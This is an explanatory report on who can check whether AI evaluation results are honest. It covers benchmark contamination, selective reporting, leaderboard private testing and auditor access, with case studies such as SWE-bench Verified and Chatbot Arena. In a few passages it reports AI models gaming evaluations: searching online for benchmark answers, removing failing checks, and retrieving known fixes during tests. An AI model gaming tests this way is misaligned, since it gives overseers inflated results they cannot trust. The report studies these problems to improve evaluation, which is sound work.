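# Who should check that AI evaluators report their results honestly

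## What an evaluation claims, and what there is to check

AI evaluations test what AI models can do, how safely they behave and what risks they bring. Companies that train models publish test scores when they release them. Customers choosing a product, investors, and officials deciding whether a model needs restrictions all act on those scores. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) point out that evaluations serve at once as marketing, a governance tool and evidence for or against regulation, and that the companies selling AI play a key role in designing them. So a published score is often a claim by someone with an interest in the result.

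The claim usually has a simple form. For example, a company might announce that "our model scores 60% on benchmark B". Several people would have had to make choices before anyone could write that sentence.

### From the questions to the announcement

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. Suppose benchmark B consists of 500 science questions. Its makers, perhaps a university group, wrote the questions and correct answers, and decided how to score half-right answers and how much to publish. Some benchmark makers put everything online, while others keep back a holdout set, which is a set of questions that nobody who trains models can see. *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, describes a programme built on this idea, in which developers volunteer their models for testing on hidden data in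 a closed environment.

The developer is the company or laboratory that trains the model. If B's questions or answers get into the developer's training data, this contamination can raise the model's score above what it would get on fresh questions. Developers also train models in training environments, which are tasks with an automatic grader that rewards success. A benchmark with an automatic scoring rule already has the parts of a training environment, so turning it into one takes little work.

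The evaluator then runs the test and reports the result. Very often, the evaluator is also the developer. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* records a keynote in which Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence, said that in standard practice "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

The evaluator has to choose a test setup: the prompts, tools, number of attempts and computing budget that the model gets. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) treats prompt formats and settings as part of what a test measures. These choices can change the score. Suppose the model gets a certain kind of question right half the time. With one attempt per question, it scores 50% on that kind. If the evaluator allows four independent attempts and counts a question as solved when any of them succeeds (a rule called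 pass@4), the expected score is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%, which is also an accurate result.

Some choices are harder to see. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), joint guidance from nine countries and the European Union, tells evaluators to record how much reasoning effort they allowed, whether the model's safeguards were on, and which provider served the model. The provider matters because the same model can have materially different capabilities depending on who serves it.

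Evaluators also tune the setup by trying out prompts and keeping the ones that work. The International Network asks them to tune on one part of the questions and report the score on another part that they have not looked at. It calls the failure to separate the two one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this work. As a rule of thumb, 70–80% of the items go to tuning and 20–30% to the final score. For B that leaves only 100 to 150 questions for the final score. If the questions are a random sample from a larger pool, the standard error of a score p on n questions is √(p(1−p)/n). For a score of 60% on all 500 questions, that is 2.2 percentage points, and the 95% range is roughly 56% to 64%. On 125 questions it is 4.4 points and the range is about 51% to 69%, so an evaluator who sets questions aside for the final score reports a less precise result than one who scores all 500.

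Evaluators then grade the answers. A program can mark multiple-choice answers. For open answers, evaluators often use a second language model with a marking scheme, and they should compare its marks with human marks on a sample. They should also record the model version and settings, and keep the logs, which are the full record of what went into the model and what came out. Finally, someone at the company picks a figure for the announcement and writes a sentence to present it.

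### Four requirements of an honest result

Honesty can require four different things of "60% on B", and each calls for different evidence.

- The number is what the run produced. The grader marked 300 of 500 answers correct and the company reported that. The logs would settle the matter, provided they are complete and genuine.
- The run represents all the runs made. If the company tried eight setups, got scores between 51% and 60%, and published only the 60%, the number is accurate and the reader still gets the wrong idea. To find this out, a checker needs a list of every run, including the ones nobody meant to publish.
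- The questions were not trained on. Here a checker needs to search the training data, or else to test the model on questions that the developer could not have had.
- The conclusion follows from the number. A score on B supports a claim about questions like B's. It does not support "our model reasons like a working scientist" without a good deal of further evidence.

A result can meet some of these and fail the rest. For example, a company could truthfully report the only run it ever made, even though the model had memorised the questions.

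The last requirement differs from the others because checking it takes little secret information. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* reduces the check to asking what someone is claiming, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two. Its example of a faulty inference is the step from "solves International Mathematical Olympiad problems" to "reasons like an expert mathematician". The conclusion may well be true on other evidence, but the olympiad score does not establish it.

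Researchers call this link between score and claim construct validity, and benchmarks are often weak on it. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 benchmark articles from leading conferences, found that almost all had weaknesses in how they defined the ability being tested, chose tasks, scored answers or drew conclusions. One weak area was enough to count, and the review covers research articles rather than company announcements, so it does not show how often companies overclaim. It does suggest that companies often rely on flawed benchmarks. Repeating the test won't fix that, because a benchmark can give the same score every time and still miss much of the ability it is supposed to cover, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes.

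### Fabrication, selective reporting and honest error

Fabrication means publishing a number that no run produced. Selective reporting means publishing only the favourable results, each of which can be true. In an honest error, the evaluator believes the published number, but it is wrong or doesn't mean what it seems to.

Evaluators can easily make honest errors that leave a score too high or too low. The International Network lists models that search for the benchmark's answers online or remove the checks they are failing, which raises the score if nobody reads the transcripts. It also lists models running in a degraded state, for instance because the provider has compressed them or someone has misconfigured the conversation format. To catch degraded models, it advises evaluators to see whether a few early results roughly match the developer's published scores and to investigate large discrepancies.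 This is sensible debugging, but it causes a problem when the evaluation is meant to check the developer's score. If the developer published 60%, an outsider who gets 50% will look for a bug, but one who gets 60% has no such reason to look, so a matching result is weaker evidence than it appears.

Selective reporting is also closer to good practice than the definitions suggest, and a team can do it without bad faith. A team that tries eight prompts and keeps the best may see itself as finding out what the model can really do, which the guidance on tuning encourages. The practice stays honest if the team takes its final score from questions it didn't use for tuning and keeps a record of the settings it tried and dropped.

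All of these cases look the same from outside. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, or whether "negative findings were softened or withheld". They want the most demanding audits to rule out deception as well as error, but concede that the two highest of their four proposed levels of assurance are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. For now, an outsider has a better chance of showing that a number is wrong than of showing why it is wrong.

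### Testing a model and auditing a claim

Suppose an outside group runs benchmark B on the same model and gets 57%. This probably doesn't show that the company misreported its result, since a different prompt, a different provider or ordinary variation between runs could account for the three-point difference. The group has learned something about the model but much less about the company's claim, because it still doesn't know what the company's own run produced, how many other runs there were, or what was in the training data.

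Evaluating a model means running a new test on it. An audit, as used here, checks someone else's claim against evidence and stated criteria. To check a claim of "60% on B", an auditor would ask for the logs, the list of runs and a search of the training data, and might never query the model. The terms sometimes overlap. Brundage and colleagues use "verification" for confirming a specific claim and "evaluation" for measuring or analysing a system or the organisation behind it, and the audits they propose include both.

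METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models and which outsiders kept calling an auditor, made the best-known statement of the difference between evaluating and auditing. It wrote in 2024 that it had not intended to claim to have audited anything, and that nobody should regard it as having "audited" OpenAI's GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude. It called that early work informal pilots or research collaborations. All of it was under non-disclosure agreements, so METR had neither the right nor the duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Nobody had formally agreed that the findings would inform the decision to release. METR's access was also inadequate. According to OpenAI's documentation, the testers could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further for particular tasks) and never had the version that OpenAI released.

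METR has since published assessments of several companies' models, but it remains cautious. Lucas Sato, a METR staff member, described its report on GPT-5 as "not intended as a robust formal oversight artifact".

*We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, a guide from the audit firm BABL AI, describes the roles in ISAE 3000, an established standard for assurance outside traditional financial audits. One party is responsible for the thing under examination, one measures it against criteria, one commissions the engagement, and a separate practitioner gives the assurance. The responsible party may also be the measurer, so a developer can score its own model under this standard. But a result like "60% on B" usually comes without assurance from a separate practitioner.

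Public debate tends to treat these jobs as one. *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026), an article on new California laws about evaluators, introduces them as professionals "who audit systems on behalf of the companies that create them". Yet *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, September 2026) reports that no standard exists for what a rigorous AI audit involves. The British AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which dates from before February 2025, said that independent tests can help verify companies' claims, but that the science was too young for anyone to certify a system as safe.

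### Who the evaluators are

At least six kinds of organisation run tests and report results.

- Developers test their own models, with the fullest access and the most to gain from a good score.
- Benchmark makers write the questions and often publish the first scores on them.
- Leaderboards rank many models side by side, using their own tests or results that others send in.
- Nonprofits such as METR publish research and assessments; METR lives mainly on donations and takes no funding from AI companies, though they give it free use of their models.
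- Commercial testers and audit firms do the work for a fee.
- Government institutes, such as the AI Security Institute in Britain and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States, test models and write guidance for other evaluators.

Most of these can act as third-party evaluators, meaning they are neither the model's developer nor its customer. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of leading developers, says that outside assessments may, "where appropriate", help confirm safety claims, add methodological independence and supplement expertise.

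The label on the organisation gives us limited information, because different parties can control different steps of one test. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) separates authority over a test's design from authority over its resources (computing power, data, funding and access to the model). In a 2025 joint exercise by government institutes, Kenyan researchers built tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and no document shows Kenya running a model. In the twelve African projects that the paper also covers, evaluators who controlled the design but not the resources never had more than partial independence. The sample is small and was coded from documents, but the distinction also applies to commercial testing. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing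 Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), the leading companies largely decide what gets assessed, who does the testing, who pays, what is made public and how people interpret it.

Limited access also restricts what outside auditors can check. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* reports that they typically work through the same public interface as any paying customer and rarely see training data. They can therefore rerun benchmark B and argue about whether the company's conclusion follows from its score. But they cannot count the runs that the company left out, and they can only look for indirect signs that the model trained on the questions. The question for each of the four requirements is therefore who can check it and what the company would have to let them see.

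## How training on a benchmark changes what its score means

A score of 60% on a benchmark supports a claim about a model's ability only if the model had to work out the answers. If it was trained on the benchmark's questions or very similar ones, the same score is weaker evidence of its ability. Developers often train on such questions without meaning to, and some never find out.

### Questions in the training text

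Language models first learn from a very large collection of text, much of it from the web (pretraining), and developers then train them further on smaller, selected material (post-training). Test questions can end up in the data for either stage. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, lists the usual sources: web pages that quote benchmark items, synthetic data built from benchmark problems, and public datasets that include the test questions. Its developers searched all their training data for strings of eight tokens (words or parts of words) that also occur in a benchmark item, and removed the documents that matched closely. They acknowledge that this won't find paraphrased or translated items.

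Paraphrased test questions can enter training data by accident. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes how this happened with GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. GPQA comes as a single file, which the hosting site labels "train" by default. The developers' software selected files by label, so paraphrased GPQA questions ended up in the training data in English and machine-translated German. The developers tracked the model's benchmark scores throughout this stage of training and saw no suspicious jump. Members of the public were able to find the mistake shortly after release because the developers had published the dataset.

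Outsiders could also check Olmo 3, another model with public training data. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test, a set of logic puzzles, in material for one stage of post-training. The Olmo team had been reporting ZebraLogic scores and has since fixed the error. The researchers also looked for what they call semantic duplicates, training items that share little wording with a test question but teach its solution. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the competition problems in CodeForces. When they ran the filters that developers describe in their reports, the best one removed 6.5% of these duplicates.

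The MBPP figure sounds worse than it is. One MBPP exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list, which any large body of code will contain somewhere. For tasks this simple, it may be impossible to keep everything equivalent out of the training data.

A developer can search its training data for test material, even if the search misses a lot, but outsiders usually can't. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) report in *Position* that most models have no public figures on the overlap between training and test data, and that third parties cannot measure it directly without the training data.

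### Training environments close to the test

In post-training, developers also use training environments, which they may build from the benchmark's own tasks or from new tasks of the same kind, with the same tools and style of grading. A developer can know which it used, because somebody wrote, bought or generated every task.

*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) gives an example of a developer's check. It compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, including three versions of Terminal-Bench, which tests models on command-line work. The comparison covers exact wording, near-duplicates and similarity of meaning, but leaves out the reference answers and private scoring criteria. It could therefore catch a reused problem but would probably miss a training task whose grader rewards the same unstated requirements as the test.

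Outsiders have to infer from a model's behaviour what it was trained on. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* describes 2,544 runs of the open model Kimi K3 on LatchBio's own biology benchmarks. The model's reasoning kept referring to a "grader", even where none existed. This suggests that the model was trained a lot on graded tasks, but it doesn't show which ones.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) has more specific evidence about a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Some Terminal-Bench tasks have hidden tests that enforce rules missing from the instructions. For example, one task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale without specifying vocal ranges. When the researchers asked the model to list its instructions, it gave all four ranges that the hidden test checks. With such prompts, it produced hidden rules on 34 of 66 tasks, compared with 6 of 66 for Kimi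 K3. During ordinary work on the tasks, K3.1 Pro did so on 9 of 63 and K3 on 1 of 63.

An automatic judge did the counting. Some of these rules can be guessed, since vocal ranges are standard textbook material, and Kimi K3's 6 out of 66 roughly shows how often guessing works. A rise to 34 is hard to explain by better guessing alone. The study also cites earlier work by Schaeffer and Räuker, who edited a task file to contradict a hidden rule and found that Kimi K3.1 kept applying the old one.

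### Choosing a version by its score

Developers train many versions of a model with different data or settings and keep the ones that do best. If they judge "best" by benchmark B, information about B gets into the final model even though no question from B was in the training data. *BAITBENCH* (2026) describes this as a leak through the evaluator rather than the data, because someone who repeatedly queries the same held-back questions ends up fitting the model to them.

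The practice is ordinary. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, note that the developers of Gemma and Llama 3 settled their mixtures of pretraining data through extensive comparisons on benchmarks. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) goes a step further and selects pretraining documents by their similarity to benchmark examples. A developer that keeps its logs knows how many versions it compared and on which tests. An outsider sees one finished model. (Developers can also test several private variants on a public leaderboard and publish the best, which is a form of selective reporting.)

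### What a leak does to the score

For copied questions, simple arithmetic gives the size of the effect. Let c be the share of questions that leaked, p the model's true success rate on questions it has not seen, and r its success rate on the leaked ones. Then

observed score = (1 − c)p + cr

Suppose a quarter of the questions leaked (c = 0.25), the model can solve 40% without the leak (p = 0.40), and it gets 95% of the leaked ones right (r = 0.95). The observed score is 0.75 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.95 = 0.30 + 0.2375, or 53.75%, which is 13.75 points higher than it would be without the leak.

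In general, a leak adds c(r − p) to a model's score, where c is the share of questions that leaked, r is the model's success rate on those questions after the leak, and p is its true success rate. Leaks therefore help weak models most. A model that can already solve 90% of the questions would gain only 1.25 points from the same leak. An outsider who knows only the score can't work out c, r or p from it. A score of 53.75% could also come from a model with a true rate of 53.75% and no leak.

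The value of r depends on how well the model learned the leaked material. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) measured the effect in a controlled experiment with 2,048 new programming tasks. Each task had four options, and the right one depended on a private fact that could not be deduced from the task, so a model without that fact could only guess. Singh trained one version of a model on the facts for half the tasks and another version on the facts for the other half, then compared the two on every task. Training on the facts raised accuracy from about 25% by only 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, depending on the model and programming language, even though each training record appeared 32 times. The gain persisted when Singh paraphrased the tasks. So r = 0.95 describes questions that a model has learned very thoroughly, and mere exposure may raise scores much less.

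The formula also assumes that the leaked questions are as hard as the rest, and that training on them doesn't help with the rest. The second assumption can fail badly. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on copies of half of MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories. Accuracy rose from 66% to about 88% on that half, and to 87% on the other half, which the model had not trained on. In a more realistic experiment, the 10,000 training examples included four reworded duplicates of each leaked question. Three models trained this way scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen half than the same models did after clean training, though for Olmo 3, part of the difference came from the clean version getting worse. An auditor who deleted the leaked questions and rescored the rest would miss this effect on the unseen questions.

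### Testing with fresh questions

If a score depends on familiarity with particular questions, it should fall when the model is tested on new questions of the same kind and difficulty. The hard part of this method is making sure the new questions are equally difficult.

GSM8k was a standard set of school maths problems when Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write a parallel set, GSM1k, without help from any language model. Writers aimed for a set number of solution steps, a second group solved every problem independently, and the final 1,205 problems were chosen so that their answers were similar in size to GSM8k's. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected by chance. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems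 and 4.36 new ones, so the new set was, if anything, slightly easier.

Some models nevertheless did up to 8% worse on GSM1k than on GSM8k, and whole model families showed a gap at almost every size. The strongest models of the time showed almost no gap. Their training data may still have included GSM8k problems, since a model that can solve nearly all such problems has little to gain from having seen them. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8k's text tended to have larger gaps, but the relationship was loose (a Spearman r² of 0.36), so memorisation probably explains only part of the gap.

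The newest comparison of this kind, from November 2026, tests programming agents. Lo and Lo's MaxxBench takes 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, and changes a requirement or the starting code, for example by requiring lowercase filenames. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the comparison with two models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the modified ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. These drops are larger than those on GSM1k, but an added requirement can also make a task harder, so familiarity with the original tasks may not explain the whole drop.

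A gap between a model's scores on two different benchmarks is even weaker evidence of contamination. VentureBeat reported that Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro and zero on another, DeepSWE, and took this as a sign that some mid-tier models had been overperforming on easier, potentially contaminated tests. But DeepSWE's tasks are harder, and a weak model could fail them all even if it had never seen a leaked question.

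### Memorisation probes and markers

A more direct approach is to try to make the model reproduce the test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* did this with four public base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further. The researchers showed each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. They counted another test item as leaked only if the model wrote out the complete question, its options or context, and the reference answer, none of which was in the prompt.

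Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of Python problems, along with the reference solutions. One solution included the original's misspelling "examble". The model also reproduced 85% of OpenBookQA, a science quiz, and 80% of GSM8K. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval, none of OpenBookQA and 0.8% of GSM8K. It is hard to think of an innocent explanation for the ERNIE results, other than that the benchmarks leaked into its training data by accident.

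The study then recalculated the scores with every leaked item marked wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which took it from first place among the four models to last. An adjusted score shows how many points are free of detected leaks, which isn't the same as what the model can do. In the worked example above, marking the leaked quarter wrong would give 30%, well below the true 40%. ERNIE's GSM8K score fell from 91.2 to 17.2, but only a fifth of the questions could still earn points, and it got about 86% of those right. If that fifth was new to the model, the leak added roughly 5 points, not 74. If the model had also seen much of that fifth without memorising it word for word, the true figure is lower than 86%, and nobody outside Baidu can tell by how much.

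Probes can also miss leaks. In *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026), researchers trained open models on Arabic translations of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The training could raise the models' English scores even when two standard English-language probes missed the leaked questions. Singh adds that post-training can weaken the signals that probes rely on.

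Benchmark makers can put a random sequence of characters, known as a canary string, in every test file. Developers can then delete any document that contains the string from their training data, and outsiders can check whether a model can complete it. But this filter misses copies of the questions that lack the string. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that answers to benchmark questions turn up online in research papers, on blogs and in discussions on the code-hosting site GitHub. The people who post them may not copy the string. Anthropic's post ends with a section headed "Canary string". If other posts about a test also include its string, a model could learn the string without being trained on any of the questions. Reciting the string is therefore weaker evidence that a model was trained on the test than reciting a question from it.

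### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is the best-known case of a benchmark becoming less useful as a measure. Its 500 tasks come from real bugs in public Python projects. The model has to fix each bug, and hidden tests check whether the fix works. OpenAI published this version in August 2024, after experts had filtered out faulty tasks from an earlier set, and developers widely used it to advertise new models. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised others to do the same.

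OpenAI gave two reasons. The first was that some tasks were faulty. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests rejected correct fixes because they required a particular implementation, such as a function name that the task never mentioned. Others tested for features that the description left out. By this count, about 82 of the 500 tasks were flawed. A model that failed all of them could score at most about 84%, and the best result at the time was 80.9%.

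The second reason was contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the task didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning included the fact that this parameter had appeared in a later version of the software. A model could hardly pass these flawed tasks without outside knowledge, so passing them was evidence that it had some. But that knowledge need not have come from the benchmark, because a model trained on the release notes of a popular programming library would also know such details.

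OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. GPT-5 could see the correct fix, so a second model checked that it hadn't revealed too much. All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. OpenAI published examples but no count, so we can't estimate c or correct anyone's score. Nor is the evidence enough to establish OpenAI's conclusion that improvements "increasingly reflect how much the model was exposed to the benchmark". Still, the faulty tests alone would have been reason enough to stop using the benchmark at these scores, and the findings count against OpenAI's own model as much as its rivals'.

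Ganhotra (2026) concludes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every leaderboard should publish an audit trail, including checks for leakage and a second score on any cleaner subset of the benchmark.

Replacing the benchmark helped only briefly. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, where its probes found fewer and milder cases. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a post from the coding-tool company Cursor, then reported that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8 Max's successes on SWE-bench Pro came from retrieving the known fix during the test. This fault in the test setup inflates the score just as a training leak does, though blocking access to the internet and the project's history largely removes it. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* names DeepSWE as one of three new benchmarks that could replace the whole SWE-bench family, including SWE-bench Pro, but the two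 models in the November study lost 13 and 16 points on DeepSWE when its tasks were altered.

### Does practice build real ability?

A developer could object that much of this is just teaching. If a model practises thousands of programming tasks and gets better at programming, its higher score is accurate. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues largely agree. They distinguish training on the test questions, which is malpractice, from "training on the test task", which they consider acceptable or at least unavoidable.

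If training on a benchmark builds a general skill, scores should also rise on other benchmarks for that skill. Spiesberger and colleagues tested this with Olmo 3 and got mixed results. Training on reworded MBPP exercises raised accuracy on HumanEval, a different set of Python problems, from 55% to 67%. Training on MuSR raised MuSR scores by about 20 points but did not raise scores on a similar test built from detective stories. However, the model scored close to chance on that test throughout, so this is weak evidence that the training didn't carry over. For coding agents, *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) cites work by Shibaev and colleagues, who found limited transfer from optimising on one coding benchmark to other evaluations.

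Practice can also build a real skill other than the one the benchmark is meant to measure. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that newer models beat older ones on MMLU in its usual form, where the model is given four options and picks a letter. When they instead used the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability as a continuation of the question, the newer models' advantage disappeared. The newer models had become better at multiple-choice tests, but not necessarily more knowledgeable.

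So the objection holds for narrow claims. A model trained on tasks like B's may really be good at them, which is useful to a customer with exactly those tasks. But that doesn't show that the model reasons or programs better in general, and it doesn't make a comparison fair when only one model has had that training.

### Giving every model the same practice

To compare models, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose equalising practice instead of policing it. Before the test, the evaluator trains every model on enough of the same task-related material that earlier practice no longer gives an advantage. They liken this to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude did better. The organisers did not ban altitude training, and athletes everywhere took it up.

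Researchers compared 56 base models. At equal compute, models trained after November 2023 scored 7 points higher than older ones on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. The researchers then trained all the models on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. After this training, the gaps were small and statistically insignificant. Models moved by an average of 7.7 places in the GSM8K ranking, and one moved by 21.

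Such heavy training doesn't seem to erase real differences between models, since those that had used more computing power in pretraining still scored higher afterwards. The researchers also gave some of the older models extra practice, which reproduced the kind of gap they had seen between old and new models. The gap disappeared when they trained the older models with and without extra practice equally.

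However, the result depends on which dataset the model practises on. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) found that one model's accuracy on a maths test varied by over 16% with the choice of practice dataset. Their alternative needs no training set, because the model first learns the format from a single solved example. It then practises on the test questions without seeing the answers, and earns a reward when its answer agrees with the majority of its attempts. Varying the solved example changed the result by less than 1%. Specially tuned maths models had led their common base model by an average of 27 points, but this lead almost vanished under the new method. Models that had learned from the outputs of the stronger DeepSeek-R1 kept a consistent lead, so the method can preserve real differences.

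Equal practice works when the evaluator has suitable material, can train every model, and wants to know which model has more potential after adaptation. It suits researchers choosing an open base model, but rarely works for commercial models that outsiders can only query. It also doesn't suit a customer who wants to know how a product performs as sold. Nor can it remove answers to B that a model has already memorised.

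### What the model alone can show

An outsider with access only to the model can sometimes prove that particular test questions were in the training text. To prove that they weren't, a checker has to search the training data, because paraphrases, translations and later training all hide the traces.

Practice in environments close to the test is harder to identify. When a test's hidden rules appear in a model's reasoning, they point to specific test content, but finding them depends on luck and on being able to read the reasoning. A drop on fresh questions shows that the score doesn't carry over, but copied questions, close practice, or choosing model versions by their score could each cause it. To tell these causes apart, a checker needs the list of training environments, where each came from, and what its grader rewards.

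Choosing between versions of a model by their benchmark scores leaves no distinctive trace in the model. To detect it, a checker would need the developer's log of which versions were compared and on which tests.

A checker should ask for access to the data itself, rather than rely on a developer's statement that it found no overlap. The German and English model's developers had a procedure for excluding test questions and believed it had worked. Outsiders caught the error because they could search the data themselves.

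## How selective reporting raises a score without a false number

A developer can keep every test question out of its training data, run each test properly and record the results correctly, and still give readers a false idea of its model by publishing only some of the results. It might test ten versions of a model and announce only the best score, try several test setups and report the one with the highest score, or run twelve benchmarks and mention six.

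### The arithmetic of picking the best

Suppose a company submits N versions of a model to a leaderboard, and all of them are equally good, with a true score of 1,300. The leaderboard measures each version with some random error, because it can only collect so many votes or ask so many questions. Assume that the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s. Any single score is then right on average, but the highest of the N scores is too high on average:

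expected excess = s × ∫ x · N · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(N−1) dx

Here φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution of the standard normal. For N = 10, the integral comes to about 1.54. With s = 10 points, picking the best has these effects:

| Versions tested | Expected excess | Points if s = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56s | 5.6 |
| 3 | 0.85s | 8.5 |
| 10 | 1.54s | 15.4 |
| 27 | 2.00s | 20.0 |
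| 50 | 2.25s | 22.5 |

So a company that tests ten versions can expect to publish a score of about 1,315. Suppose a rival has a better model, with a true score of 1,310, and submits it once. The weaker model would score higher 24% of the time if its company also submitted one version, but 68% of the time if the company published the best of ten scores.

The margin of error printed beside the score does not account for selective reporting. The true value falls below the 95% range 2.5% of the time for a single score, but 22% of the time for the best of ten.

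Real versions depart from these assumptions, most importantly by differing in quality. Suppose their true scores also vary, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The best of ten then scores about 34 points above the average version, of which about 27 reflect a real difference in quality and 7 are error. The published score describes that version more accurately than it would if all ten were equally good. It is still a poor basis for comparing companies if the rival could enter only one version, and the 27 points show higher quality only in whatever the leaderboard measures.

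The errors may also be correlated, because every version answers the same questions on a fixed benchmark, so a lucky choice of questions helps them all. A correlation of ρ multiplies the excess by √(1−ρ), which halves it at ρ = 0.75. But developers also learn from each result and adjust the next version, which can raise the final score by more than N blind tries would.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

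The best-documented case concerns Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Its operator, LMArena (now called Arena), scores each model by estimating its strength from its wins and losses. On this scale, a lead of D points means an expected win rate of 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)), so a model with a 15-point lead should win about 52% of the votes. Few users would notice that difference, but it can move a model up several places in the ranking.

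Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined data on 2 million battles, 243 models and 42 providers from January 2024 to April 2025. The paper discloses that several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

To find private tests, the researchers collected about 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They counted 27 private variants from Meta, 10 from Google, and none from academic laboratories. Meta's total rose to 43 when they included the separate leaderboard for images. These counts are uncertain because models sometimes get their maker wrong. Meta's may also have been unusually high because it was about to launch Llama 4. The researchers never saw the private scores, so they showed that Meta could choose from 27 variants but not that it chose the one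 with the highest score.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena denied favouring anyone. It said it had published its rules on pre-release testing in March 2024 and that any provider could submit as many variants as capacity allowed. It also said that large companies submitted more because they built more, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025. But it promised to state explicitly that everyone could test several variants, which suggests that its earlier rules hadn't made this clear. LMArena (2025) added this statement to its leaderboard policy that May.

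LMArena also pointed out that it only published the score of the model a company released, so companies couldn't simply report their highest test score. The software developer Simon Willison objected that this left out the most interesting point, which was that a company could test dozens of models and then release the one that scored highest.

### How much the private tests were worth

Singh and colleagues tried this themselves by submitting two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B to LMArena without saying that they were the same. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the two margins of error overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is true, but a company can gain from noise if it can keep the higher score. Two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.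 That gap is a little over twice its standard error, so voters probably did prefer one version.

The two sides also published different estimates of the total effect. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points. LMArena put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each.

Most of this disagreement is about whether to count real differences between variants. Singh and colleagues' formula gives a standard error of about 347/√n points after n votes, or 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. The best of 50 identical variants should then score about 14 points too high, which is close to LMArena's figure. (The paper gives 17.7 because it uses the approximation √(2 ln N), which is somewhat too high.) The 50-point figure is larger because it assumes that the variants really differ. LMArena argued in its technical reply, *Feedback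 on Figure 7*, that such differences are not a problem because part of a benchmark's purpose is to help select the best model.

LMArena is right that the gain from real differences isn't an error in the released model's score. But Singh and colleagues also objected to unequal access, and a company that could try 27 variants on real voters had an advantage over one that had to guess which version they would like.

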